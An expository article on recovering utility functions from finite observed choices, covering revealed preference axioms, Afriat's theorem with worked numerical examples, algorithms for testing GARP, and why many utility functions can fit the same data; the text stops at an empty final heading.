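# Recovering an agent's utility function from finite observed choices

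## What the observer sees and what is to be recovered

An observer sees an agent choose one option from a set and records both the choice and the set. After a finite number of these observations, the observer looks for a utility function that explains the choices. This function assigns each option a number, higher for options the agent prefers, so that every recorded choice has the highest number in its set. A useful function also predicts what the agent will choose from sets the observer has never seen it face.

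Economists study this problem as revealed preference, mostly with shoppers as the agents. Computer scientists study a version in which the agent acts over many steps, and call it inverse reinforcement learning. The agent can also be a machine. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies the economists' methods to a radar that adapts its signals to the drone it is tracking. The observer controls the drone, watches how the radar responds to its manoeuvres, and wants to know whether the radar is maximising anything and, if so, what.

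The economic work began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on purchases. His weak axiom forbids direct reversals, so a shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B is affordable should not buy B on another day when A is affordable. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, point out that Samuelson, and later Hendrik Houthakker, assumed that an economist can see the entire demand function, meaning what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income. Real data cover only finitely many purchases, a case Sydney Afriat took up in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which circulated in 1964 and was published in a journal in 1967. Machine learning researchers took up the problem three decades later. Stuart Russell posed it in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*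 (1998), partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized it and gave the first algorithms.

### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference relation is a ranking of options. Economists usually require it to be complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options (ties allowed). Transitive means that if the agent likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, it likes x at least as much as z. A utility function U represents the ranking when U(x) ≥ U(y) holds exactly when the agent likes x at least as much as y. U rationalises a set of data if, in every observed choice, no available option had a higher utility than the one chosen.

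The numbers in a utility function are largely arbitrary. Suppose an agent prefers cocoa to coffee and coffee to tea, and an observer assigns the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1. Utilities of 1000, 10 and 1 would lead to the same choice from every possible menu. In general, if f is a strictly increasing function, then f(U(x)) ≥ f(U(y)) exactly when U(x) ≥ U(y), so the best option on any menu is the same under U and f(U). Choices among sure things therefore reveal only the agent's ranking of the options (ordinal utility), no matter how many choices are observed. Recovering cardinal utility, in which the sizes of differences are also meaningful, requires another kind of evidence.

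Krishnamurthy concludes from this that a single best estimate of the utility function is not useful and that the observer should report a set of functions. The conclusion is reasonable, but the argument is incomplete. Two functions that differ only by an increasing transformation make identical predictions about sure options, so an observer who wants to predict those choices can use either. The problem is that finite data usually also leave many functions that agree on every recorded choice but rank the unseen options differently.

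Choices among lotteries can supply the cardinal information. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and an agent that maximises expected utility ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. If tea has utility 0, coffee 0.4 and cocoa 1, a fair coin toss between tea and cocoa has expected utility 0.5, so the agent prefers the toss to a sure coffee. Replacing each utility with its square root preserves the ranking of the three drinks but raises coffee to about 0.63 while the toss stays at 0.5, so the agent would now prefer the coffee. Only changes of the form a + bU, with b positive, preserve every choice among lotteries. They do so because the expected value of a + bU is a plus b times the expected value of U. Utility is then fixed except for its zero point and scale, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius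 or Fahrenheit.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. Their construction also gives a way to measure that function. The observer assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The middle outcome's utility is p. With finitely many choices, the observer learns only an interval containing that utility. For example, if coffee is the middle outcome and the agent chooses it over a lottery with a 0.3 chance of the best outcome, but chooses the lottery when that chance is 0.6, coffee's utility lies somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6. This method assumes that the agent maximises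 expected utility, which people in laboratory experiments do not reliably do.

### Purchases, pairs and sequences of actions

The classic data are purchases. On each of T occasions, the observer records a list of prices p and the bundle x that the agent bought, where x lists the quantity of each good and p·x is the bundle's total cost. For example, an agent with 12 to spend on two goods with prices 1 and 2 might buy 6 units of the first and 3 of the second. The agent could have bought any other bundle costing 12 or less, so this one purchase gives a comparison between the chosen bundle and infinitely many alternatives. Economists say that the chosen bundle is revealed preferred to all of them.

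A purchase also tells the observer the direction of the gradient of U at the chosen bundle. The gradient ∇U(x) lists how fast utility rises with a little more of each good. If one good gave more extra utility per unit of money than another, the agent could gain by shifting its spending. So when U is smooth and the best affordable bundle contains some of every good, the gradient there must be proportional to the prices. That is, ∇U(x) = λp for some positive number λ, which is the extra utility from one more unit of money. With U(x) = ln x₁ + ln x₂, the agent above buys 6 and 3, and the gradient there is (1/6, 1/3), which is 1/6 times the prices (1, 2). The observer can learn the gradient's direction from the prices, but not its length, because λ is unknown.

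Slopes are most informative when U is concave, meaning that U(αx + (1−α)y) ≥ αU(x) + (1−α)U(y) for all x and y and every α between 0 and 1. Such a function has diminishing returns along any straight line and never rises above its tangent planes, so U(y) ≤ U(x) + ∇U(x)·(y − x). Afriat's theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which a utility function can explain a finite list of purchases, relies heavily on this inequality. However, concavity depends on the particular numbers U assigns, and an increasing transformation can destroy it. For example, x₁x₂ ranks bundles containing some of both goods in the same order as ln x₁ + ln x₂, but only the latter is concave.

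Picks from pairs are simpler but less informative. If the observer offers a and b and the agent picks a, the observer concludes that U(a) ≥ U(b). Each pick gives only one comparison, and twenty options make 190 pairs. But the options can be anything, including lotteries, and need no prices or quantities.

In a sequential problem the agent's action changes what it will face next. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives this as the difference between inverse reinforcement learning and most work on eliciting preferences, which deals with single-step decisions. The standard model is the Markov decision process. In the form that Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses, it has six parts:

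- a set of states the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which say how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action;
- probabilities for the starting state;
- a reward function R, which gives the agent a number at each step, depending on the state, the action and the state that follows;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, by which the agent shrinks rewards for every step it has to wait.

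A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each state. A policy's value function gives the expected sum of discounted rewards starting from each state, and an optimal policy maximizes that sum from every state.

A bird is either at its nest or in a field, and at each step it can stay or fly to the other place. Staying gives a reward of 1 in the field and 0 at the nest, and flying in either direction gives −2. With γ = 0.9, staying in the field forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the nest, flying to the field and staying there has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, while never leaving has a value of 0. The optimal policy is therefore to fly to the field and stay, and its value function is 7 at the nest and 10 in the field.

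An observer who treated the flight as a single-step choice would conclude that the bird prefers flying to resting, which is backwards. The bird's choice also depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.5, the field is worth only 2, the flight is worth −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, and a bird with the same rewards never leaves the nest. The observer must therefore know or assume γ, and Skalse shows that even a mildly wrong discount factor can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

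"Finite data" also means something different here. In much of the theory, the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in states where nobody has watched it. Two of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell use the whole policy. The third uses a finite set of observed trajectories (recorded runs of states and actions), which they regard as the more realistic case.

Whatever the kind of record, the observer has to assume two things. The first is that the agent considered every option on the menu. A shopper who buys an orange may never have noticed the apples, in which case the purchase is no evidence of how the shopper ranks the two. The second is that the agent kept the same utility function throughout. If someone buys ice cream in July and soup in January, an observer who pools the two purchases and ignores the weather may wrongly conclude that the choices contradict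 each other.

### Why a constant function fits everything

A utility function that gives every option the same number rationalises any data, because whatever the agent picks is among the best options available. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that, without further restrictions, the hypothesis that a consumer maximises utility therefore has no testable implications. The same problem arises with sequential choices. Every policy is optimal if the bird's reward is 0 at every step, and also if it is 1 at every step, since every policy is then worth 10.

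We therefore have to start with some assumption about the utility function. For purchases, the usual one is that more is better, meaning that adding to any good in the bundle raises utility. (A weaker version, local non-satiation, assumes only that there is a better bundle arbitrarily close to every bundle.) Some data can't be explained under this assumption. Suppose an agent buys the bundle (2, 5) at prices 1 and 2, and buys (5, 2) at prices 2 and 1, spending 12 each time. On the first occasion, (5, 2) would have cost 9, so the agent could have bought that bundle plus more of both goods. It chose (2, 5) instead, so U(2, 5) must exceed U(5, 2). On the second occasion the positions are swapped, so U(5, 2) must exceed U(2, 5). Only a function that violates the assumption, such as a constant function, can fit both choices. With only one good, the assumption can't rule out the choices of an agent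 that spends all its money, because every increasing function fits them. Krishnamurthy therefore requires at least two goods.

The assumption that more is better works for quantities because they have a natural order, which nests and fields lack. For pairs, the observer can read each pick as a strict preference, which excludes the constant function but treats an arbitrary choice between two equally good options as a real ranking. Sequential problems have no equally natural restriction. Ng and Russell identify the abundance of fitting reward functions as a key issue, and they use heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

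### Three questions to keep apart

Once an assumption has excluded the constant function, which fits any data, the observer can ask whether any remaining utility function fits the choices. If none does, the agent made mistakes, changed its tastes, or was never maximising a function of the assumed kind.

The set of utility functions that fit the observed choices is normally large, and knowing that at least one fits doesn't tell us how large. In *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, Da Silva and Bonini (2026) distinguish data that fit some single ordering from data that identify the ordering, and note that results for finite data often establish only that such an ordering exists.

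The observer cannot tell from the choices alone which of the fitting functions to use, since all of them explain the choices equally well. The answer depends on what the observer wants the function for. Skalse notes that a wrong account of the agent's motives is acceptable to someone who only wants a machine to imitate the agent, but not to someone who wants to know the motives. Predicting choices in new circumstances also requires more than a good fit. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give such prediction as a reason to recover rewards, because a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward function still applies. This is true of the agent's actual reward function, but Skalse finds that the ambiguity is too great to guarantee such transfer for a function that merely fits.

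The bird example shows how this goes wrong. The bird's flight to the field is consistent with a flight cost of 2 or 8, since even at 8 the flight is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, which is more than the 0 it gets by staying. Suppose a storm now blows the bird back to the nest on half of its attempts. The bird should keep trying if the flight cost is 2, because trying until it gets through is worth about 4.5, but it should stay in the nest if the cost is 8, because a single attempt loses more than it can expect to gain.

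## Testing choices for consistency and building a utility function

An observer who assumes that more is better can use simple arithmetic to check whether any utility function fits a list of purchases and, if one does, to construct an example.

Suppose an agent makes two purchases. At prices (1, 1), with 8 to spend, it buys (4, 4). At prices (1, 4), with 12 to spend, it buys (6, 1.5). The observer first calculates what each bundle would cost at each set of prices.

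| Prices | Cost of (4, 4) | Cost of (6, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 (bought) | 7.5 |
| (1, 4) | 20 | 12 (bought) |

When the agent bought (4, 4), it could have bought (6, 1.5) and spent the remaining 0.5 on a little more of both goods. It chose (4, 4), so U(4, 4) must exceed U(6, 1.5). We can't infer a preference between the two bundles from the purchase of (6, 1.5), because (4, 4) cost 20 at the time and the agent had only 12.

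Let pₜ be the prices on occasion t and xₜ the bundle the agent bought. Then xₜ is revealed preferred to a bundle z if z cost no more, meaning pₜ·z ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and strictly revealed preferred if z cost less. If U rationalises the data and more is better, then U(xₜ) ≥ U(z) whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to z, and U(xₜ) > U(z) whenever it is strictly revealed preferred.

The implication holds in only one direction, because an agent can prefer one bundle to another without its purchases revealing it. Suppose an agent has utility xy, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. It buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) with 8 to spend, and (8, 0.5) at prices (1, 16) with 16 to spend. The agent prefers (4, 4), which has utility 16, to (8, 0.5), which has utility 4. Neither purchase reveals this, because each bundle was too expensive when the agent bought the other. Krishnamurthy mistakenly states the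 implication as an equivalence.

### Cycles of two and cycles of three

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. If x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on up to xₖ, then xₖ must not be strictly revealed preferred to x₁. The purchases of (4, 4) and (6, 1.5) satisfy GARP because there is only one revealed preference between them, which can't form a cycle. The agent in the previous section that bought (2, 5) and then (5, 2) violates it because each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. Afriat called the condition cyclical consistency. Varian (1982) gave it its current name in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, which made the test a practical tool for demand data.

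Samuelson's weak axiom, or WARP, ignores cycles of more than two purchases. With two goods this makes no difference, because any data that violate GARP also contain a pair that violates WARP, a result that Dziewulski and colleagues trace to a 1958 paper by Rose. With three goods the two axioms come apart. Suppose an agent has 2 to spend on each of three days and buys:

- a kilo of rice when rice costs 2, lentils 1 and wheat 3;
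- a kilo of lentils when rice costs 3, lentils 2 and wheat 1;
- a kilo of wheat when rice costs 1, lentils 3 and wheat 2.

An agent's purchases can reveal a strict preference for rice over lentils, lentils over wheat, and wheat over rice. No utility function can represent all three preferences, yet no two of the purchases conflict, because in every pair one of the goods was too expensive when the agent bought the other. The experiment in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) gives each subject 50 budgets over three goods because, with only two goods, the experimenters could not have distinguished subjects who violate WARP from subjects whose choices are inconsistent only in cycles of three or more.

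The strong axiom, SARP, also forbids cycles of ties between different bundles. An agent that buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) one day and (5, 3) at the same prices the next satisfies GARP, because it may like the two bundles equally, but it violates SARP. SARP is the right test for an observer who assumes that every budget has a single best bundle. Definitions of WARP also differ on ties. Dziewulski and colleagues use a version that allows them, while *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, uses one that forbids them.

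### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that an agent that maximises utility satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse, that GARP is the only restriction that utility maximisation places on a finite list of purchases. For any such list, with all prices positive, the following statements are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the data.
- The data satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every s and t.
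- Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the data.

The inequalities in the third statement are the Afriat inequalities. The number uₜ is the utility of the bundle the agent bought on occasion t, and λₜ is again the extra utility from one more unit of money (its marginal utility) on that occasion.

The inequalities follow if the agent maximises a smooth, concave and increasing U. The gradient of U at xₜ is then λₜpₜ, and U never rises above its tangent plane, so U(xₛ) ≤ U(xₜ) + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ). (If the agent bought none of some good, U's slope in that good may be less than λₜ times its price, but the inequality still holds because xₛ can't contain less of the good than xₜ does.) On occasion t, xₛ would have cost pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) more than xₜ. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of money is worth at most λₜ, so xₛ can't be better than xₜ by more than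 λₜ times the difference in cost.

For the two purchases, the cost differences are 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 and 20 − 12 = 8, so the Afriat inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 0.5λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 8λ₂.

The values u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both, since 0 ≤ 0.5 and 1 ≤ 8.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5λ₁ + 8λ₂. The utilities cancel in the same way around any cycle of purchases, so the cost differences, each multiplied by its λ, must add up to zero or more. If none of the differences in a cycle is positive and at least one is negative, no positive λs can achieve this, and GARP forbids exactly these cycles. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, point out that GARP does permit cycles in which the unweighted differences add up to less than zero. Afriat's theorem shows, surprisingly, that whenever the choices satisfy GARP, a single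 set of positive λs works for all the cycles at once.

### Why maximising utility implies GARP

Suppose a locally non-satiated U rationalises the data. If xₜ is revealed preferred to z, the agent could have afforded z, so U(xₜ) ≥ U(z). If xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to z, the agent could also have afforded every bundle close enough to z. Local non-satiation means at least one of those bundles is better than z. Since xₜ is at least as good as that bundle, U(xₜ) > U(z).

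Suppose the data contain a cycle that GARP forbids. Utility never rises along the cycle from x₁ back to x₁, and it falls at least once, so U(x₁) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

### Building the utility function

Given a solution to the Afriat inequalities, the observer can write down a utility function directly. Each purchase defines a plane whose height at a bundle z is uₜ + λₜpₜ·(z − xₜ). This plane passes through height uₜ at xₜ and slopes upwards in proportion to the prices. The fitted function takes the height of the lowest plane at each bundle:

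U(z) = min over t of uₜ + λₜpₜ·(z − xₜ).

The function U is the lower envelope of the planes. It is continuous, and strictly increasing because every plane slopes upwards in every good. It is also concave. At a mixture αy + (1−α)z of two bundles, each plane's height is the same mixture of its heights at y and z, which are at least U(y) and U(z). The value of U at the mixture is therefore at least αU(y) + (1−α)U(z).

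It remains to show that U rationalises the data. Plane s has height uₛ at xₛ, and by the Afriat inequalities no other plane is lower there, so U(xₛ) = uₛ. Take any bundle z that the agent could have afforded on occasion s. Since z cost no more than xₛ, plane s is no higher at z than at xₛ. Therefore U(z) ≤ uₛ + λₛpₛ·(z − xₛ) ≤ uₛ = U(xₛ), so no bundle the agent could have afforded on occasion s has higher utility than xₛ.

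For the two purchases, the planes are 1 + (x + y − 8) and 0 + (x + 4y − 12), so

U(x, y) = min(x + y − 7, x + 4y − 12).

At (4, 4) the planes have heights 1 and 8, so U = 1. Any bundle that costs 8 or less at prices (1, 1) has x + y ≤ 8, so its utility is at most 1 and (4, 4) was an optimal choice. At (6, 1.5) the planes have heights 0.5 and 0, so U = 0. Any bundle that costs 12 or less at prices (1, 4) has x + 4y ≤ 12, so its utility is at most 0 and (6, 1.5) was also optimal.

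The λs also behave as the marginal utility of money should. If the agent had 9 to spend instead of 8 at prices (1, 1), it could reach a utility of 2, for example by buying (4.5, 4.5). The extra unit of money adds 1 to utility, which equals λ₁.

The planes cross where y = 5/3, and the function's indifference curves (lines of equal utility) bend there. Above that line the agent would give up one unit of the first good for one unit of the second, and below it would give up four. Between bends the curves are straight, so the fitted function often has many optimal bundles. At prices (1, 1), for example, the agent bought (4, 4), but (2, 6) costs the same and also has utility 1. The function is consistent with the purchase, but an observer could not have used it to predict which of these bundles the agent would buy. If the data satisfy SARP, as these do, the observer can break the ties with a method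 described by Dziewulski and colleagues. It subtracts from each plane a small, strictly convex term that is zero at the bundle the agent bought, so that every budget has a single best bundle.

### From GARP to the inequalities

The step from GARP to the Afriat inequalities is the hard part of the theorem. Afriat's proof is correct only when there are no ties, meaning that no bundle costs exactly as much as a different one that the agent bought. Diewert in 1973 and Varian in 1982 gave complicated proofs that cover ties. Fostel and colleagues found a simpler proof that handles one purchase at a time.

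Let aᵢⱼ = pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ), which is how much more xⱼ would have cost than xᵢ when the agent bought xᵢ. If this number is negative, xᵢ is strictly revealed preferred to xⱼ. Without ties, the construction goes as follows:

1. Find a bundle that is not revealed preferred to any of the others. There must be one. Otherwise the observer could start at any bundle, step to one that it is revealed preferred to, and keep going. With finitely many bundles the walk would eventually return to a bundle it had already visited, completing a cycle of strict preferences, which GARP forbids.
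2. Set that purchase aside and repeat with the rest until only one purchase remains. Give it any utility and λ = 1.
3. Bring the other purchases back in reverse order. When purchase n returns, choose uₙ low enough that uₙ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢaᵢₙ for every purchase i already in place.
4. Choose λₙ large enough that uⱼ ≤ uₙ + λₙaₙⱼ for every purchase j already in place. A large enough λₙ always exists, because step 1 guarantees that every aₙⱼ is positive.

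In the example, (6, 1.5) is not revealed preferred to (4, 4), so the observer sets it aside and gives (4, 4) the values u₁ = 1 and λ₁ = 1. When the observer adds (6, 1.5) back, u₂ can be at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the observer picks 0. Then 1 ≤ 0 + 8λ₂ must hold, so λ₂ must be at least 1/8, and the observer picks 1. Other values within these limits would have given other utility functions.

Ties cause a problem in step 4. If aₙⱼ = 0, raising λₙ does nothing to the inequality, which requires uₙ to be at least uⱼ, but step 3 puts a ceiling on uₙ. Fostel and colleagues avoid this conflict by changing the smaller problem before solving it. Wherever aₙⱼ = 0, they replace aᵢⱼ with aᵢₙ if aᵢₙ is smaller. The altered numbers still satisfy GARP. If they contained a forbidden cycle with an altered step from i to j, the observer could replace that step with two steps in the original data, from i to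 n and from n to j. Because the step from n to j has a cost difference of zero, the result would be a forbidden cycle in the original data, which contains none.

A solution to the altered problem has uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢaᵢₙ for every i, because the altered number that replaces aᵢⱼ is at most aᵢₙ. The observer then sets uₙ to the smallest of the values uᵢ + λᵢaᵢₙ. This is the largest value step 3 allows, and it is at least uⱼ, as the tie requires. The remaining inequalities, where aₙⱼ is positive, hold once λₙ is large enough.

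### Why the data never contradict concavity

The theorem implies that if any locally non-satiated utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too. An observer therefore cannot learn from a finite list of purchases that the agent's utility function is not concave.

Choices from budgets with fixed prices don't reveal every preference. Suppose an agent has utility x² + y², so it prefers extremes to mixtures. On every budget it spends everything on the cheaper good. An agent with utility x + y is willing to do the same, so the concave function x + y rationalises everything the first agent buys. Yet the first agent prefers the bundle (8, 0) to (5, 4), while the second prefers (5, 4). Paul Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness". Changing the prices would not show the observer which preference the agent has, but offering it a choice between those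 two bundles alone would.

The other reason is that utility is ordinal. Polisson and Renou (2016) show this in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’* with a proof that fixes all the utilities before any of the λs. In their example, an agent buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and ranks the bundles in that order, from best to worst. When the agent bought (2, 2), the bundle (4, 1) cost 2 more and (2, 1) cost 2 less. The bundle halfway between them, (3, 1), cost the same as (2, 2), but the agent chose (2, 2). A concave utility function gives (3, 1) at least the average of the utilities of (4, 1) and (2, 1). The utility of (2, 2) must therefore also be at least that average, so the increase in utility from (2, 2) to (4, 1) can't be bigger than the increase from (2, 1) to (2, 2).

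Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for (2, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 1) would violate this requirement. But the purchases don't fix the sizes of the steps between utilities, so the observer can shrink the upper one. Polisson and Renou use 0, 1/2 and 3/4, with λs of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which satisfy all the Afriat inequalities. With finitely many bundles, the observer can always shrink the steps enough going up the ranking. If the agent maximises expected utility, however, its choices among lotteries do fix the relative sizes of the steps, so data can contradict concavity.

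The construction also works when budgets are curved, as they are for some of the radars that Krishnamurthy studies, if the budget's own formula replaces the cost difference. The utility function is then the lower envelope of curved surfaces, so it is no longer guaranteed to be concave.

*The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (De Pascale and Pegon, 2026) extends Afriat's theorem to infinitely many purchases and to prices that may be zero or negative. Its axiom is weaker than GARP because it forbids only cycles in which every revealed preference is strict. In exchange, the theorem guarantees less about the fitted function, which ranks every strictly cheaper bundle below the one the agent bought but may rank a bundle of the same cost above it. The function is also only quasi-concave, meaning the bundles at least as good as any given one form a convex set.

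### Running the test

GARP concerns cycles of every length, and the number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of purchases N, so the standard algorithm avoids listing them. The observer makes a table with a row and a column for each purchase and marks cell (i, j) if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ. Warshall's algorithm then takes each purchase k in turn and marks (i, j) whenever (i, k) and (k, j) are both marked. At the end, cell (i, j) is marked if a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. The data violate GARP if, for some marked cell (i, j), xⱼ is also strictly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

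With rice, lentils and wheat, the algorithm finds the violation at once. When k is rice, it combines the preference for wheat over rice with the preference for rice over lentils and marks wheat as revealed preferred to lentils, which contradicts the strict revealed preference for lentils over wheat.

Warshall's algorithm takes about N³ steps for N choices, or 125,000 for a subject who makes 50. Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduced this to about N² steps. Their algorithm groups two choices together if chains of revealed preference run between them in both directions. The data violate GARP exactly when a strict revealed preference connects two members of the same group, because a chain within the group then completes a cycle. They also proved that no algorithm can test GARP in fewer than about N log N steps.

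These algorithms give only a yes or a no. To obtain a utility function, the observer can solve the Afriat inequalities as a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The program has 2N unknowns, the us and the λs, and about N² inequalities. For 50 choices, that means 100 unknowns and 2,450 inequalities between pairs of purchases. Linear programs can't handle a strict requirement such as λₜ > 0, so the observer requires λₜ ≥ 1 instead. If the original inequalities have a solution, they also have one that meets this requirement, because multiplying all the us and λs by the same positive number gives another solution. The observer needs only a solution to the inequalities, so the quantity to be minimised can be set to zero.

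The step-by-step construction of Fostel and colleagues finds the same kind of solution in about N³ steps, or N² when there are no ties. A general linear program is slower, but the observer can easily add requirements to it, such as a limit on how much the λs may differ.

### How demanding the test is

An agent that chooses at random can also satisfy GARP. In the two-purchase example, the budget lines cross at the bundle with 4/3 units of the second good. To violate GARP, the agent would have to buy less than 4/3 of that good at prices (1, 1), which covers one sixth of the budget line, and more than 4/3 at prices (1, 4), which covers five ninths. An agent that picked a random point on each line would do both about 9% of the time and pass the other 91%, so passing with (4, 4) and (6, 1.5) is very weak evidence that the agent is maximising anything.

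The test becomes harder to pass with more purchases and easier with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two budgets, the share is 0.82 with two goods and 0.95 with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Every cycle includes at least one bundle that is affordable only if the agent's spending leans heavily towards the goods that happened to be cheap. With many goods, few of the possible ways to divide a budget lean that heavily. Supermarket data, which cover thousands of products, are therefore unlikely to reveal violations unless the observer has a great many purchases.

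An agent that maximises utility can also fail the test if goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys (1, 0) at prices (3, 2) and (0, 1) at prices (2, 3). Each time it buys the more expensive good, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other. But if the agent had 3 to spend each time and could buy only whole units, it could afford only a single unit, of either good, and the function x + y rationalises both choices. The argument for GARP relies on the agent being able to use leftover money to get something better, which it could not do here. The problem disappears if the agent can also spend the leftover money on some divisible good, even one that the observer doesn't see.

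Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using GARP to evaluate language models. The tester asks a model to divide a budget among goods at many different prices, then checks its answers for cycles, without having to know which answers are right. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-3.5 in 2023, using two goods and a limited number of budgets, and found high but imperfect consistency. He suggests that the test may be harder to pass in richer settings, since models can answer many more questions than human subjects. Crawford and Tian's result implies that the added difficulty would have to come from the additional budgets, because adding goods alone would make the test easier. Andrews also stresses that a model can pass with a terrible objective, since GARP places no limit on which goods a model values.

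## How many utility functions fit the same choices

In the running example, an agent buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) and (6, 1.5) at prices (1, 4), and the function U(x, y) = min(x + y − 7, x + 4y − 12) fits both purchases. Relabelled versions of U, such as 2U, also fit but predict the same choices.

Other fitting functions really do disagree with U. If the observer sets u₁ to 4 instead of 1, the Afriat inequalities still hold (0 ≤ 3.5 and 4 ≤ 8), and the lower envelope becomes

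U′(x, y) = min(x + y − 4, x + 4y − 12).

Both functions give the bundle (10, 1) a utility of 2. But (4, 4) has a utility of 1 under U and 4 under U′, so an agent with utility U would choose (10, 1) over (4, 4), while an agent with utility U′ would choose (4, 4). Either agent could have made the two purchases.

There are infinitely many such rankings. The zero point and scale of utility are arbitrary, so the observer can fix u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = 1. That leaves u₁ and λ₂, and any pair with u₁ ≥ 0.5 and u₁ ≤ 8λ₂ gives a function that fits. No two of these pairs give the same ranking, because each puts the bends in the indifference curves along a different line. Economists call this set identification, meaning that the data narrow the unknown to a set of candidates rather than a single value.

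Even this family is only part of the set. All of its members rank (10, 3) above (4, 4), because (10, 3) is the more expensive of the two at both observed prices and so lies higher on both planes. An observer who tried only these functions would conclude that the agent prefers (10, 3). But the observer can add a third plane to U′:

U″(x, y) = min(x + y − 4, x + 4y − 12, 0.1x + y − 0.4).

The new plane has height 4 at (4, 4) and 1.7 at (6, 1.5), so it doesn't lower the utility of either purchase, and both are still optimal. Yet U″ gives (10, 3) a utility of 3.6, less than the 4 it gives (4, 4).

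### Rankings that all the fitting functions share

Varian's 1982 paper deals with this by identifying the rankings that all the fitting functions share. Some follow directly from the purchases. The agent strictly revealed a preference for (4, 4) over (6, 1.5), and it could have bought (10, 0.5) when it bought (6, 1.5), so every fitting function ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0.5). Every fitting function also ranks (10, 4) above (4, 4), because more is better. The fitting functions differ in how they rank (4, 4) against bundles with 10 units of the first good and between 0.5 and 4 of the second.

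Even if the agent never bought a bundle z, every well-behaved (continuous, concave and increasing) utility function that fits the choices may rank z above another bundle w. To test for this, Varian imagines that the agent did buy z, at unknown prices, and looks for prices that would keep the enlarged record consistent with GARP. For example, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from some purchase to z, that purchase can't be cheaper than z at the imagined prices. If z would be strictly revealed preferred to w at all of the permitted prices, every well-behaved fitting function ranks z above w. The restrictions on the prices are linear, so the search can be done by linear programming.

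We can do it by hand for (10, 3) and (4, 4). (10, 3) was unaffordable at both observed purchases, so the data allow it to be bought at any prices. At prices (1, 5), (10, 3) costs 25 and (4, 4) costs 24, so buying (10, 3) would reveal a preference for it. At prices (1, 7), they cost 31 and 32, so buying (10, 3) would reveal nothing about (4, 4). The data therefore don't determine how the two bundles rank, as U″ showed.

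Now suppose the agent makes two more purchases: (6, 2) at prices (1, 3), spending 12, and (8, 4/3) at prices (1, 6), spending 16. They complete a chain:

- When the agent bought (4, 4), (6, 2) also cost 8.
- When it bought (6, 2), (8, 4/3) also cost 12.
- When it bought (8, 4/3), (10, 1) also cost 16.

Every fitting function must now rank (4, 4) at least as high as (10, 1), although the agent never faced a choice between the two. They may still be equally good, because every link in the chain is a tie. The new purchases rule out U, as expected, and also U′, even though U′ ranks these two bundles correctly. With 12 to spend at prices (1, 3), an agent with utility U′ would have bought (4, 8/3), not (6, 2).

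The chain works because each budget line passes exactly through the next bundle. Purchases at arbitrary prices would usually reveal less about the agent's preferences. Even with this chain, the range of disagreement for bundles with 10 units of the first good shrinks only from 0.5–4 to 1–4.

### Predicting the next purchase

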